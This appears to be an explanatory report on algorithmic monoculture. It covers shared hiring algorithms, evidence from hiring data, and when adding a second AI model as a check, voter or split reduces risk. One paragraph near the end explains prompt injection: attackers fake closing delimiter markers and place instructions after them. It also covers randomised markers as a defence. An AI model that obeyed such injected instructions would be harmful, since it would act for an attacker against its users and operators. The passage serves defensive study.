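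| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Private evaluator | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 0 | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Ann, Cal, Ben | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | 2 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | 3 | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The algorithm ranks Ann first 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a private evaluator. Yet two firms are more likely to miss her if they both use the algorithm. Both miss her whenever it ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. If each firm uses its own private evaluator, both miss her 11.6% of the time. The first firm passes her over more often (42.9% of the time), but the second evaluates her independently and hires her in 73% of those cases. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm picks from the same ranking and hires her in only 69% of the cases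 where the first passed her over.

The firms could avoid this loss by keeping their own evaluators, but neither has a reason to. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring Ann, averaged over going first and going second.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

If the rival uses its own evaluator, switching to the algorithm raises the firm's chance of getting Ann from 44.2 to 46.3%, because the firm becomes more accurate and the two firms' evaluations stay independent. If the rival already uses the algorithm, switching raises the firm's chance by 3.1 points when it hires first and lowers it by 1.8 points when it hires second. Each order is equally likely, so the firm still gains 0.6 points on average, while its rival loses 2.5. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm,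 and each ends up with a 43.8% chance, lower than the 44.2% each would have had if both had kept their own evaluators.

### When the paradox occurs

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for evaluators of any given accuracy, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that produces this result, provided that two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than its second choice.
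- A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a weaker competitor leaves better people behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. If the rival uses it, a firm does better with its own evaluator, because an independent ranking is worth more when the firm hires second. As the algorithm's accuracy rises, the firm eventually does equally well with either one against a rival that uses the algorithm. At that point, each firm would do better if both used evaluators, because its rival would be weaker. If the algorithm then becomes slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used evaluators.

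In the example, this happens when the algorithm's factor is between about 2.13 and 2.31. Below that range, the two firms do not both adopt the algorithm. Above it, the algorithm is accurate enough that sharing it beats using two private evaluators.

The loss is often small. In the example, the chance that either firm hires Ann falls from 88.4% to 87.6%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with a different kind of noise in which the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. In another of their cases, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under another common model of ranking, sharing an algorithm has no effect beyond that of its accuracy. With 15 candidates and one type of noise, a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

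Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set a limit on the damage. In their model, any number of firms choose among any number of private and shared rankings of candidates. Once no firm can gain by changing its choice, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible set of choices would give. They call this reassuring, but it still allows a loss of up to half. The guarantee also assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A ranking with a systematic bias against some applicants can break the second assumption. The guarantee weakens as the bias grows, and if the bias has no limit, there is no guarantee.

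These results concern the quality of firms' hires. A firm would find the harm hard to notice, because its hires may be slightly better than if it alone gave up the algorithm.

### The same people shut out everywhere

The more familiar complaint is that uniform decisions harm applicants. In their 2022 paper on the "algorithmic leviathan", Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warned that a shared algorithm could exclude the same people from opportunities everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan recount a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Kyle Behm was rejected from job after job, then learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. The argument is that if the firms had used different algorithms, another one might have hired him.

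Hedden and Raghavan reply that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by the next, even if both use the same ranking. Once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the second firm. And if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without work whichever system the firms use.

Their example has three candidates and two firms with one job each. Suppose we know nothing about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. Under one shared algorithm there are six possible rankings, and Cal goes without a job in the two that put him last. With two algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings, and Cal misses out in 12 of them:

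- In six pairs, the first firm ranks Ann top (two rankings) and the second firm puts Ben above Cal (three rankings).
- In the other six, the first firm ranks Ben top (two rankings) and the second firm puts Ann above Cal (three rankings).

His chance of missing out is one third either way, because there is always one person too many.

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared estimate can change who gets them. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each firm makes offers to everyone whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. If firms share one estimate, an applicant gets a job only if that estimate is high enough. If each firm makes its own, an applicant needs only one high estimate to get a job, so the cutoff rises until the number of hires matches the number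 of jobs. With many firms, and if very large errors are rare enough, almost all the jobs then go to the best applicants, because a strong applicant's highest estimate nearly always beats a weaker one's. A shared estimate therefore leaves out more of the people whom firms would have hired with perfect information than separate estimates do.

But applicants who do get jobs get ones they like better, on average, under the shared estimate, because anyone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take their first choice. For some strong applicants, the shared estimate therefore means a better chance of their favourite job but a worse chance of getting any job. It also reduces the advantage of people who can send many applications.

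Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm might still shut out a whole social group. If every available algorithm ranks all the members of one group or another last, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude some group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, the mixture carries the greater risk, because it can leave a whole group without jobs even though no single algorithm ranks all its members last. They conclude that the risk depends on the particular algorithms, and that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm produces all the outcomes.

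### Where the number of places is not fixed

The reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan agree that if firms hire everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, more people get jobs under separate algorithms, but they point out that this is because there are then more jobs. They see no evidence that using different algorithms would lower unemployment much.

They extend the argument to lending by assuming that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend and that borrowers can take on only so much debt. The assumption of a fixed supply of money is less convincing in lending, because a lender that approves everyone above a set score may be able to raise more when more people pass.

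Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three such lenders, and 900 of them would repay. Each lender's model wrongly refuses 10% of the people who would repay and wrongly approves 10% of those who would not. If all three lenders use the same model, 90 good borrowers get no loan anywhere, and 10 bad ones are approved. If the three models err independently, only about one good borrower gets no loan, but about 27 bad borrowers find a lender. The critics are right that the shared model excludes more people in this case, but fewer bad borrowers get a loan.

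Medicine is further from the hiring case, because a correct diagnosis for one patient does not stop another patient from getting one. If 100 hospitals share a model that misreads a condition, nothing guarantees that someone else will benefit from the error. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work because its structure is so different. Their answer to the worry about exclusion therefore applies only where people compete for a limited number of places.

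### What hiring data show

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined real decisions by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model trained for each position scores their play. Applicants who score below 0.5 are rated "do not recommend", and employers are then unlikely to consider them. The data cover about 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

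Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the models had rejected people independently at the average rate of about 42%, roughly 3% would have got none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, which is also more than independent rejections would produce. One reason is that pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so different models often judge the same performance.

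Bommasani and colleagues also asked the vendor to score a sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, people would have to apply to 25 positions within a realistic range, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

For comparison, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, the companies' rejections were roughly independent of one another. This supports the idea that the shared vendor matters, although the two datasets cover different jobs and kinds of decision.

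The study does not measure how good the applicants were. Some may have failed everywhere because they suited none of the jobs, in which case careful independent assessors would have rejected them too. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to separate shared errors from hard questions. The data also end at the screening stage. Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screen is worth little to someone who does not then get the job, so more rejections at that stage need not mean more unemployment.

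The records did reveal a problem that the totals had hidden. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for discrimination. But when the researchers tested each position separately, about 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. They could do this because one vendor held the records for 156 employers. This supports Hedden and Raghavan's point about detection, although the shared records helped only because the researchers checked each position.

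In an experiment reported in *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten language models from different companies a job advertisement and two invented applicants, and asked which to call for interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished assistant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of applicants excluded was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the finished ones.

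Most of the increase seems to come from better judgment. The finished models gave more weight to skills, job history and degree subject, so they agreed more often about who was the stronger applicant. Every choice gave one of the two applicants an interview, so agreement could only concentrate the same number of interviews on fewer people.

The results for age are more troubling. All ten finished models favoured younger applicants to some degree, and post-training had shifted eight of them further against older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about groups depends on what we know of the algorithms' biases, and here the biases all run in the same direction. An employer who switched from one of these models to another would still be using one that favours younger people. However, the applicants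 were short synthetic profiles, and real employers may use the models differently.

### Lost information

Hedden and Raghavan think two objections to shared algorithms are stronger than the one about exclusion. The first is that using a single algorithm discards independent information. This loss explains both the missed chances to hire Ann and Peng and Garg's result for large markets.

They doubt that the loss is as large in practice. Both models assume that separate evaluators make independent errors, but people share prejudices. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Peng and Garg's result also depends on errors that are rarely extreme. If very large errors are common enough, a weak applicant can outscore a strong one by luck, and with many firms, independent hiring becomes no better than a lottery. A firm that can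 choose its own method also has a reason to look for good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

### Too little exploration

The objection they find perhaps most compelling concerns learning over time. If recruiters happen to scroll past someone's profile a few times, a hiring platform may treat this as evidence that the person is a poor candidate and stop showing the profile. Nobody then finds out whether the platform was wrong, and if every recruiter uses that platform, the mistake can last.

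Hedden and Raghavan analyse this with a bandit problem. People arrive one at a time and choose between two options whose success rates they do not know. Everyone picks the option with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop choosing it, so its record never recovers.

Under monoculture, everyone sees one common record of results, while under polyculture, separate groups see only their own. Suppose that, given what everyone knows at the start, a group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. With one common record, society then has a 20% chance of never learning which option is better. With five separate groups, all five would have to settle on the worse option, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, the common record is always more likely to fail in this way.

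Success here means that someone who later pooled all the records could identify the better option. Until someone pools them, a group that has settled on the worse option keeps using it, so separate groups help society learn but don't necessarily help each member.

Hiring forces some exploration, because firms that agree on the best candidate cannot all hire that person. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate judgments did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan add that real platforms such as Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some less promising options to learn about them. Small differences in people's tastes, or a few people who ignore the recommendations, can also provide enough exploration for everyone.

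### One model built from many

Both objections assume that the shared algorithm has no more information than each separate one. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a supplier could instead combine the separate algorithms into one, called an ensemble, and give it to everyone. At the least, the ensemble could reproduce the separate algorithms' decisions. It can often do better, because each decision uses all the information. If 25 firms each estimate a candidate's value with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.5, the error of their average estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

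In simulations of a single round of hiring, the combined model chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. In the repeated version, the combined model hired much better people over time than the separate algorithms did and was about as good at revealing who the best candidates were. These simulations do not include attacks, faulty updates or withdrawals, and a combined model would expose all its users to them at the same time.

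Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that it is less clear whether anyone could build such a model. One firm might use a personality test and another might look at social media. Collecting both for every candidate costs money, and each may add too little to justify the expense for a central supplier. Combining the judgments of hiring managers at many firms would mean asking all of them, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. With language models, an employer can easily run several on each application and average their scores, but models from different companies share many errors, so averaging would help much less than the simulations suggest.

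## Deciding whether a second model lowers the risk

The fifth link in the monoculture argument is that variety would have prevented the loss. For AI models, that means a different model would have got the case right and someone would have acted on its answer. Before paying for a second model, an organisation can estimate how often both would happen, but the result depends on how it would use that model.

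In the worked example, each of the two models is wrong on 5% of case types, and both are wrong on about 1.7%. So when one errs, the other is right about two times in three. These figures are invented, and an organisation would replace them with joint error rates measured on its own cases.

### A check, an extra part or a split

A hospital could run both models on every case and send disagreements to a doctor. If the doctor always settles them correctly, harm occurs only when both models are wrong, so harmful errors fall from 5% to about 1.7% of case types. If the models failed independently, the rate would be 0.25%. The second model is still useful, but it removes about two-thirds of the harmful errors instead of 95%.

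The hospital could instead give the second model a separate task. Suppose one model summarises a patient's records, the other suggests a treatment, and a mistake by either one harms the patient. Harmful errors then rise from 5% to about 8.3% (5 + 5 − 1.7, where 1.7% is the share of cases in which both err), because the second model adds another way for the patient to be harmed. The same reasoning applies if both models can read confidential records and a leak from either would do damage.

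A regulator or a hospital group could also split the 100 hospitals evenly between the two models. The chance that all 100 are wrong about a case type falls from 5% to 1.7%, while the chance that some are wrong rises from 5% to 8.3%. On average, five hospitals are still wrong, but the standard deviation falls from 21.8 hospitals to about 17.6.

| Use of the second model | Independent errors | These two models | Two identical models |
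|---|---|---|---|
| Check: both wrong | 0.25% | 1.7% | 5% |
| Extra exposed part: at least one wrong | 9.75% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Split: standard deviation (hospitals) | 15.4 | 17.6 | 21.8 |

When two models tend to make mistakes on the same cases, the second is less useful as a check on the first. But if a mistake by either model can cause harm, this overlap reduces the harm the second model adds, because fewer of its mistakes fall on new cases.

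Splitting the hospitals between two models doesn't lower an individual hospital's error rate, which remains 5% of case types. It reduces expected harm only if harm grows faster than the number of hospitals in error. If harm grows with the square of that number, the split reduces it by about a third. A regulator might therefore want a split that no hospital would choose for itself, especially if one model is slightly worse. An individual hospital would benefit from using both models, one as a check on the other. If all 100 hospitals did this, the average number in error would fall from 5 to 1.7.

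### When the models disagree

A disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one. In the example, exactly one model is wrong on about 6.6% of case types. If the hospital settled those cases by tossing a coin, it would get half of them wrong, and the total error rate would be 1.7 + 3.3 = 5%, the same as with one model. If a doctor settled 90% of them correctly, the total would be about 2.4%. Most of the benefit of a check therefore depends on how accurately the disagreements are settled.

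That person's judgement may not be independent either. In security work where AI models write, defend and test software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view tends to repeat the machine's mistakes. Some research on decision aids suggests that asking people for their own judgement first reduces over-reliance. In a hospital, the doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing either model's answer.

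### How well a second model finds the first one's mistakes

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Song compared reviews by the same model, in a new session without the original conversation, with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models.

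One same-model review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two same-model reviews found 64 (42.7%). But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. If the two reviewers in the mixed pair had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 of the 150 instead of 85.

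A weak second model did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, scored no higher than the same-model review on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. False alarms were common for every reviewer. About seven in ten of GPT-5.4's findings matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real faults. The same-model review did better on code, while the models from other companies did better on tutorials.

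The study has serious weaknesses. A program decided whether each finding matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Song could not compare the records of the same-model reviews with the model's raw output. The 56.7% is also the best result from several possible pairings of the same reviews. The lowest was 44.7%, compared with 30.0 to 42.7% for two same-model reviews.

Ghanem proposes a measurement that an organisation could make for any pair of a writer and a checker:

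coincident-failure ratio = share of the writer's own mistakes that the checker misses / share of independently planted mistakes that it misses

A ratio of 1 means the checker is independent of the writer. If the checker misses 45% of the writer's mistakes but 30% of mistakes from elsewhere, the ratio is 1.5, so 1.5 times as many of the writer's mistakes get through as would if the two models were independent. The ratio has to be measured again whenever either model changes.

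Getting the checker from a different company is poor evidence that the ratio is close to 1. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have separate staff, management and finances, as the usual engineering standard for independent verification requires, and still license the same model.

A conventional program can be a better check than a second model because it does not share a language model's error patterns. Examples include a rule that rejects any drug dose above a fixed limit and a program that tests code for memory errors. But such tools catch only certain kinds of error. The dose rule does not detect the wrong drug, and it misses some overdoses if someone set the limit too high. A second model that checked doses against the same limit might miss those overdoses too.

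### Letting several models vote

With three or more models, an organisation can take the majority answer without asking a person to decide. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the poor result to these shared errors, but weak models in the group would also lower the vote's accuracy. To rely on the best single model instead, an organisation would have to know in advance which one it was.

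Two studies of computer programs are more favourable to voting. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case test as the students' programs. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average group of three.

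Those averages overstate how much voting would usually help. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. More than half of the programs never failed. Voting mainly protected against choosing a very bad program, and no group of three failed on more than 419 inputs. It could not remove a mistake that two of the three programs made. The most common such mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle enclosing them, which is sometimes smaller.

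Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, that share fell to 24%. Yet the single-model groups were more reliable overall (0.94), probably because the strongest models supplied more of their programs. Five programs from a good model can therefore be more reliable than five from a mix that includes poor models.

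Accuracy alone is a bad way to choose a second model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents each model's errors as the result of a hidden factor shared by all the models, plus random noise specific to that model. The stronger the shared factor, the less each added model contributes. Suppose your current model is wrong on 5% of cases. Candidate A is also wrong on 5%, and both models are wrong on 4%. Candidate B is wrong on 8%, but both models are wrong on only 1%. Using B as a check leaves a quarter as many harmful errors as using A, even though B is less accurate. However, B disagrees with your model on about 11% of cases, compared with 2% for A, so someone has to settle far more disagreements.

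### Why market share is a poor measure

A regulator might try to judge the danger from market shares. The usual measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of each supplier's squared share. It is 1 if everyone uses one model, 0.5 if two models have half the market each, and 0.2 if five models have a fifth each.

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* shows when this index tracks the risk. If the models are equally accurate and their common errors are independent, the combined cost of errors across farms rises in step with the index. If the errors are correlated, the shares have to be weighted by how the errors vary together. For equally accurate models that give the same answer everywhere, the weighted version is

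weighted concentration = sum over all pairs of models of *wᵢ* × *wⱼ* × *rᵢⱼ*

Here *w* is a model's share of users and *rᵢⱼ* is the correlation between the errors of models *i* and *j*. The sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each model paired with itself, for which *r* is 1. With an even split and a correlation of 0.3, the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.65. The table applies the formula to the 100 hospitals.

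| Models, each with an equal share | Market-share index | Weighted concentration (*r* = 0.3) | Standard deviation (hospitals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 12.1 |

If suppliers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the weighted figure cannot fall below 0.3, however many suppliers enter the market. Market shares alone can also rank two industries in the wrong order. Five equal suppliers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 score 0.68, which is worse than two equal suppliers with a correlation of 0.3, although the industry with five suppliers looks far less concentrated.

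The fertiliser paper also works out when it is worth moving some farms to a less accurate model. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the errors of the better and worse models, *s* the part of a model's error that all its users share, *c* the covariance between the two models' common errors, and *λ* the weight that society puts on farms erring in the same direction. With many farms, moving the first few is worthwhile if

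*λ* > (*e*₂ − *e*₁) / 2(*s* *e*₁ − *c*)

Suppose the worse model's error is 20% larger and a quarter of the better model's error is common to its users. If the models' common errors are independent, *λ* has to exceed 0.4 for the second model to help. If their covariance *c* is 95% of the better model's common error, *s* *e*₁, *λ* has to exceed 8. Once *c* reaches *s* *e*₁, no weight is large enough, and moving farms to the second model only makes their advice worse.

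The paper applies this to nine ordinary prediction models (not language models) and five Moroccan cereal systems. It allowed the average farm's error to rise by at most 10%. Under its main assumptions, a mixture of models reduced the modelled loss by 11 to 42%, depending on the crop, with 57 to 92% of farms still using the most accurate model. An even split among three models exceeded the 10% limit for every crop. When the assumed correlation between the models was 0.5, the gains shrank to between 1 and 16%, and at 0.95 or above they almost disappeared. The paper assumes these correlations and the weight on combined errors instead of measuring them, so the percentages are weak evidence about real farms. The order of the results is more informative, because it shows that a modest amount of variety was enough to reduce the modelled loss while an even split lost too much accuracy.

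### Artificial diversity

Software engineers can get some of the benefit of variety without buying different products. Many attacks make a program jump to a particular place in the computer's memory, so the attacker has to know where things are. Memory layout randomisation moves them each time the program or the operating system starts. Users notice no difference, but an attack written for one layout usually jumps to the wrong place and crashes the program.

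Suppose there are 256 equally likely layouts, and an attacker targets 10,000 machines with an attack that works on only one layout. The attack takes over about 39 machines and crashes the rest. Without randomisation, it would take over all 10,000. The organisation still has only one program to buy, patch and teach. For this reason, Schneider recommended that the US Air Force move quickly from Windows XP to Vista, which randomised the operating system's layout.

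Schneider explained that the defence has limits. It works only with some probability, and the random layout has to stay secret, although the record a program leaves after a crash may reveal it. It also turns break-ins into outages, which makes it a poor fit for a system that must keep running, such as one used in combat. And it does not stop attacks that exploit an interface's intended behaviour.

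The nearest equivalent for language models protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The developer puts markers around the untrusted material and tells the model to treat anything between them as data. An attacker who knows the markers can fake the closing one and write instructions after it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes choosing the markers and the wording at random for each request, and reports that this stopped more than 98% of attacks. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) point out that an attacker can reuse any leaked markers if they come from a fixed pool, so they generate a new pair for each request. Against one attack, disguised with altered spelling and an urgent tone, this cut the success rate on a Llama model from 88% to 38%.

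An attack that still works more than a third of the time is a serious problem. It probably works because the analogy misses a critical difference between processors and language models. A processor cannot ignore a wrong memory address, but a language model can read an instruction between the markers and obey it anyway, because the attack works through the meaning of the text. A failed guess also doesn't cause a crash that would alert the operator. Random markers help against one kind of attack but don't reduce a model's ordinary mistakes.

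### Varied prompts, random decisions and different training

An operator could vary the instructions given to each copy of a model so that the copies make different ordinary mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues tried this with three kinds of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional solutions. The kind of prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed, while the choice of model had a much larger effect.

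Experiments with personas (instructions to act as a particular kind of person) have had mixed results. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models the age, occupation and other traits of 50 real people. In a game that rewarded players for giving different answers, the models still did much worse than humans, and personas did not help pairs of models to diverge. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a similar effect, persona collapse, in which models given many different personas behave alike. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) had more success by letting each model invent a persona for each prompt and by changing how randomly it picked words. The average similarity between different models' answers fell from above 0.7 to well below 0.6. But answers can differ in wording and still contain the same mistake, so lower similarity does not show that a second answer would reveal an error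 in the first.

Randomising the decision itself is easier. Hedden and Raghavan report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel prefers this to having different firms use different fixed algorithms. Suppose four employers share one screening model, and each gives every applicant it would reject a 10% chance of human review. An applicant the model always rejects then has about a 34% chance of at least one review, instead of no chance. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for randomising the allocation of scarce resources in some settings, but warns that it would be unjust in others, such as criminal justice. Randomising would make little sense in diagnosis, because replacing a model's best answer with a random one would mostly harm patients.

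Developers can also train models to make different errors. *LLMBoost* (2025) fine-tunes models one after another, training each later model on the correct answers and the previous model's mistakes so that it can correct those mistakes. This comes closest to breeding a second crop variety to resist whatever damaged the first. However, the models are used together, so if every hospital bought the same set, they would all be exposed to its remaining errors.

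When developers have a single dataset, training can only partly keep their models from making the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows that fresh training runs help with errors caused by chance but usually not with gaps in the data. For the paper's rare group of applicants, each additional 3,000 independent records cuts the chance of missing the group entirely by a factor of about 20. A company that can collect more records can easily add that many, but developers of language models who already train on much of the public internet may have few independent sources left.

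### What a second model costs

Suppose a hospital uses a second model to check 10,000 cases, each with its own case type drawn at random. Each extra model answer costs 10 cents, and a doctor reviews every disagreement for $20. The two models disagree on about 660 cases. If the doctor is always right, the reviews prevent about 330 harmful errors at roughly $43 per error. Now suppose the second model is wrong on 15% of cases and both models are wrong on 3%. The doctor then reviews 1,400 cases and prevents only 200 errors, at $145 per error. A cheap, weak checker can therefore cost more than a good one, because doctors spend time reviewing its false alarms.

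A second model also creates more work for staff, who have to write and test instructions for both models and repeat the tests when either supplier changes its model. Schneider adds that staff who move within an organisation need less retraining when all its computers are alike. A mixture of models also makes rare errors and discrimination harder to detect.

Adding a second model can also weaken security. As in a mixed computer network, an attacker can pick the weakest way in, and a second model with access to an organisation's systems gives the attacker another option, even if the organisation bought it as a check. The organisation can avoid much of this risk by letting the checking model read only the first model's answer and giving it no power to act.

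### Questions for the decision

An organisation can work through these questions in order and stop when an answer rules out a second model:

1. What loss are we trying to prevent? If the worry is that a supplier will withdraw its model, the spare has to be beyond the reach of the same decision, and shared errors matter less.
2. Does harm need both models to fail, or is one failure enough? If one is enough, a second model adds risk.
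3. On our own cases, with answers we trust, how often is the second model right when the first is wrong?
4. Who will settle disagreements, how often will they be right, and how many can they handle?
5. Would a fixed rule, a second run of the same model or a better single model prevent as many errors for less?
6. What is the cost of each error prevented, and who will measure it again when either model changes?

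A regulator deciding whether to require variety has to answer the third question for the whole industry, because no single buyer can see how its model's errors overlap with those of the models other buyers use. The regulator would need suppliers to run their models on the same private set of cases, with trusted answers, and report which ones each model got wrong. It also has to ask whether many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread over time. If they do not, splitting users between models gives some of them a worse model without any benefit.
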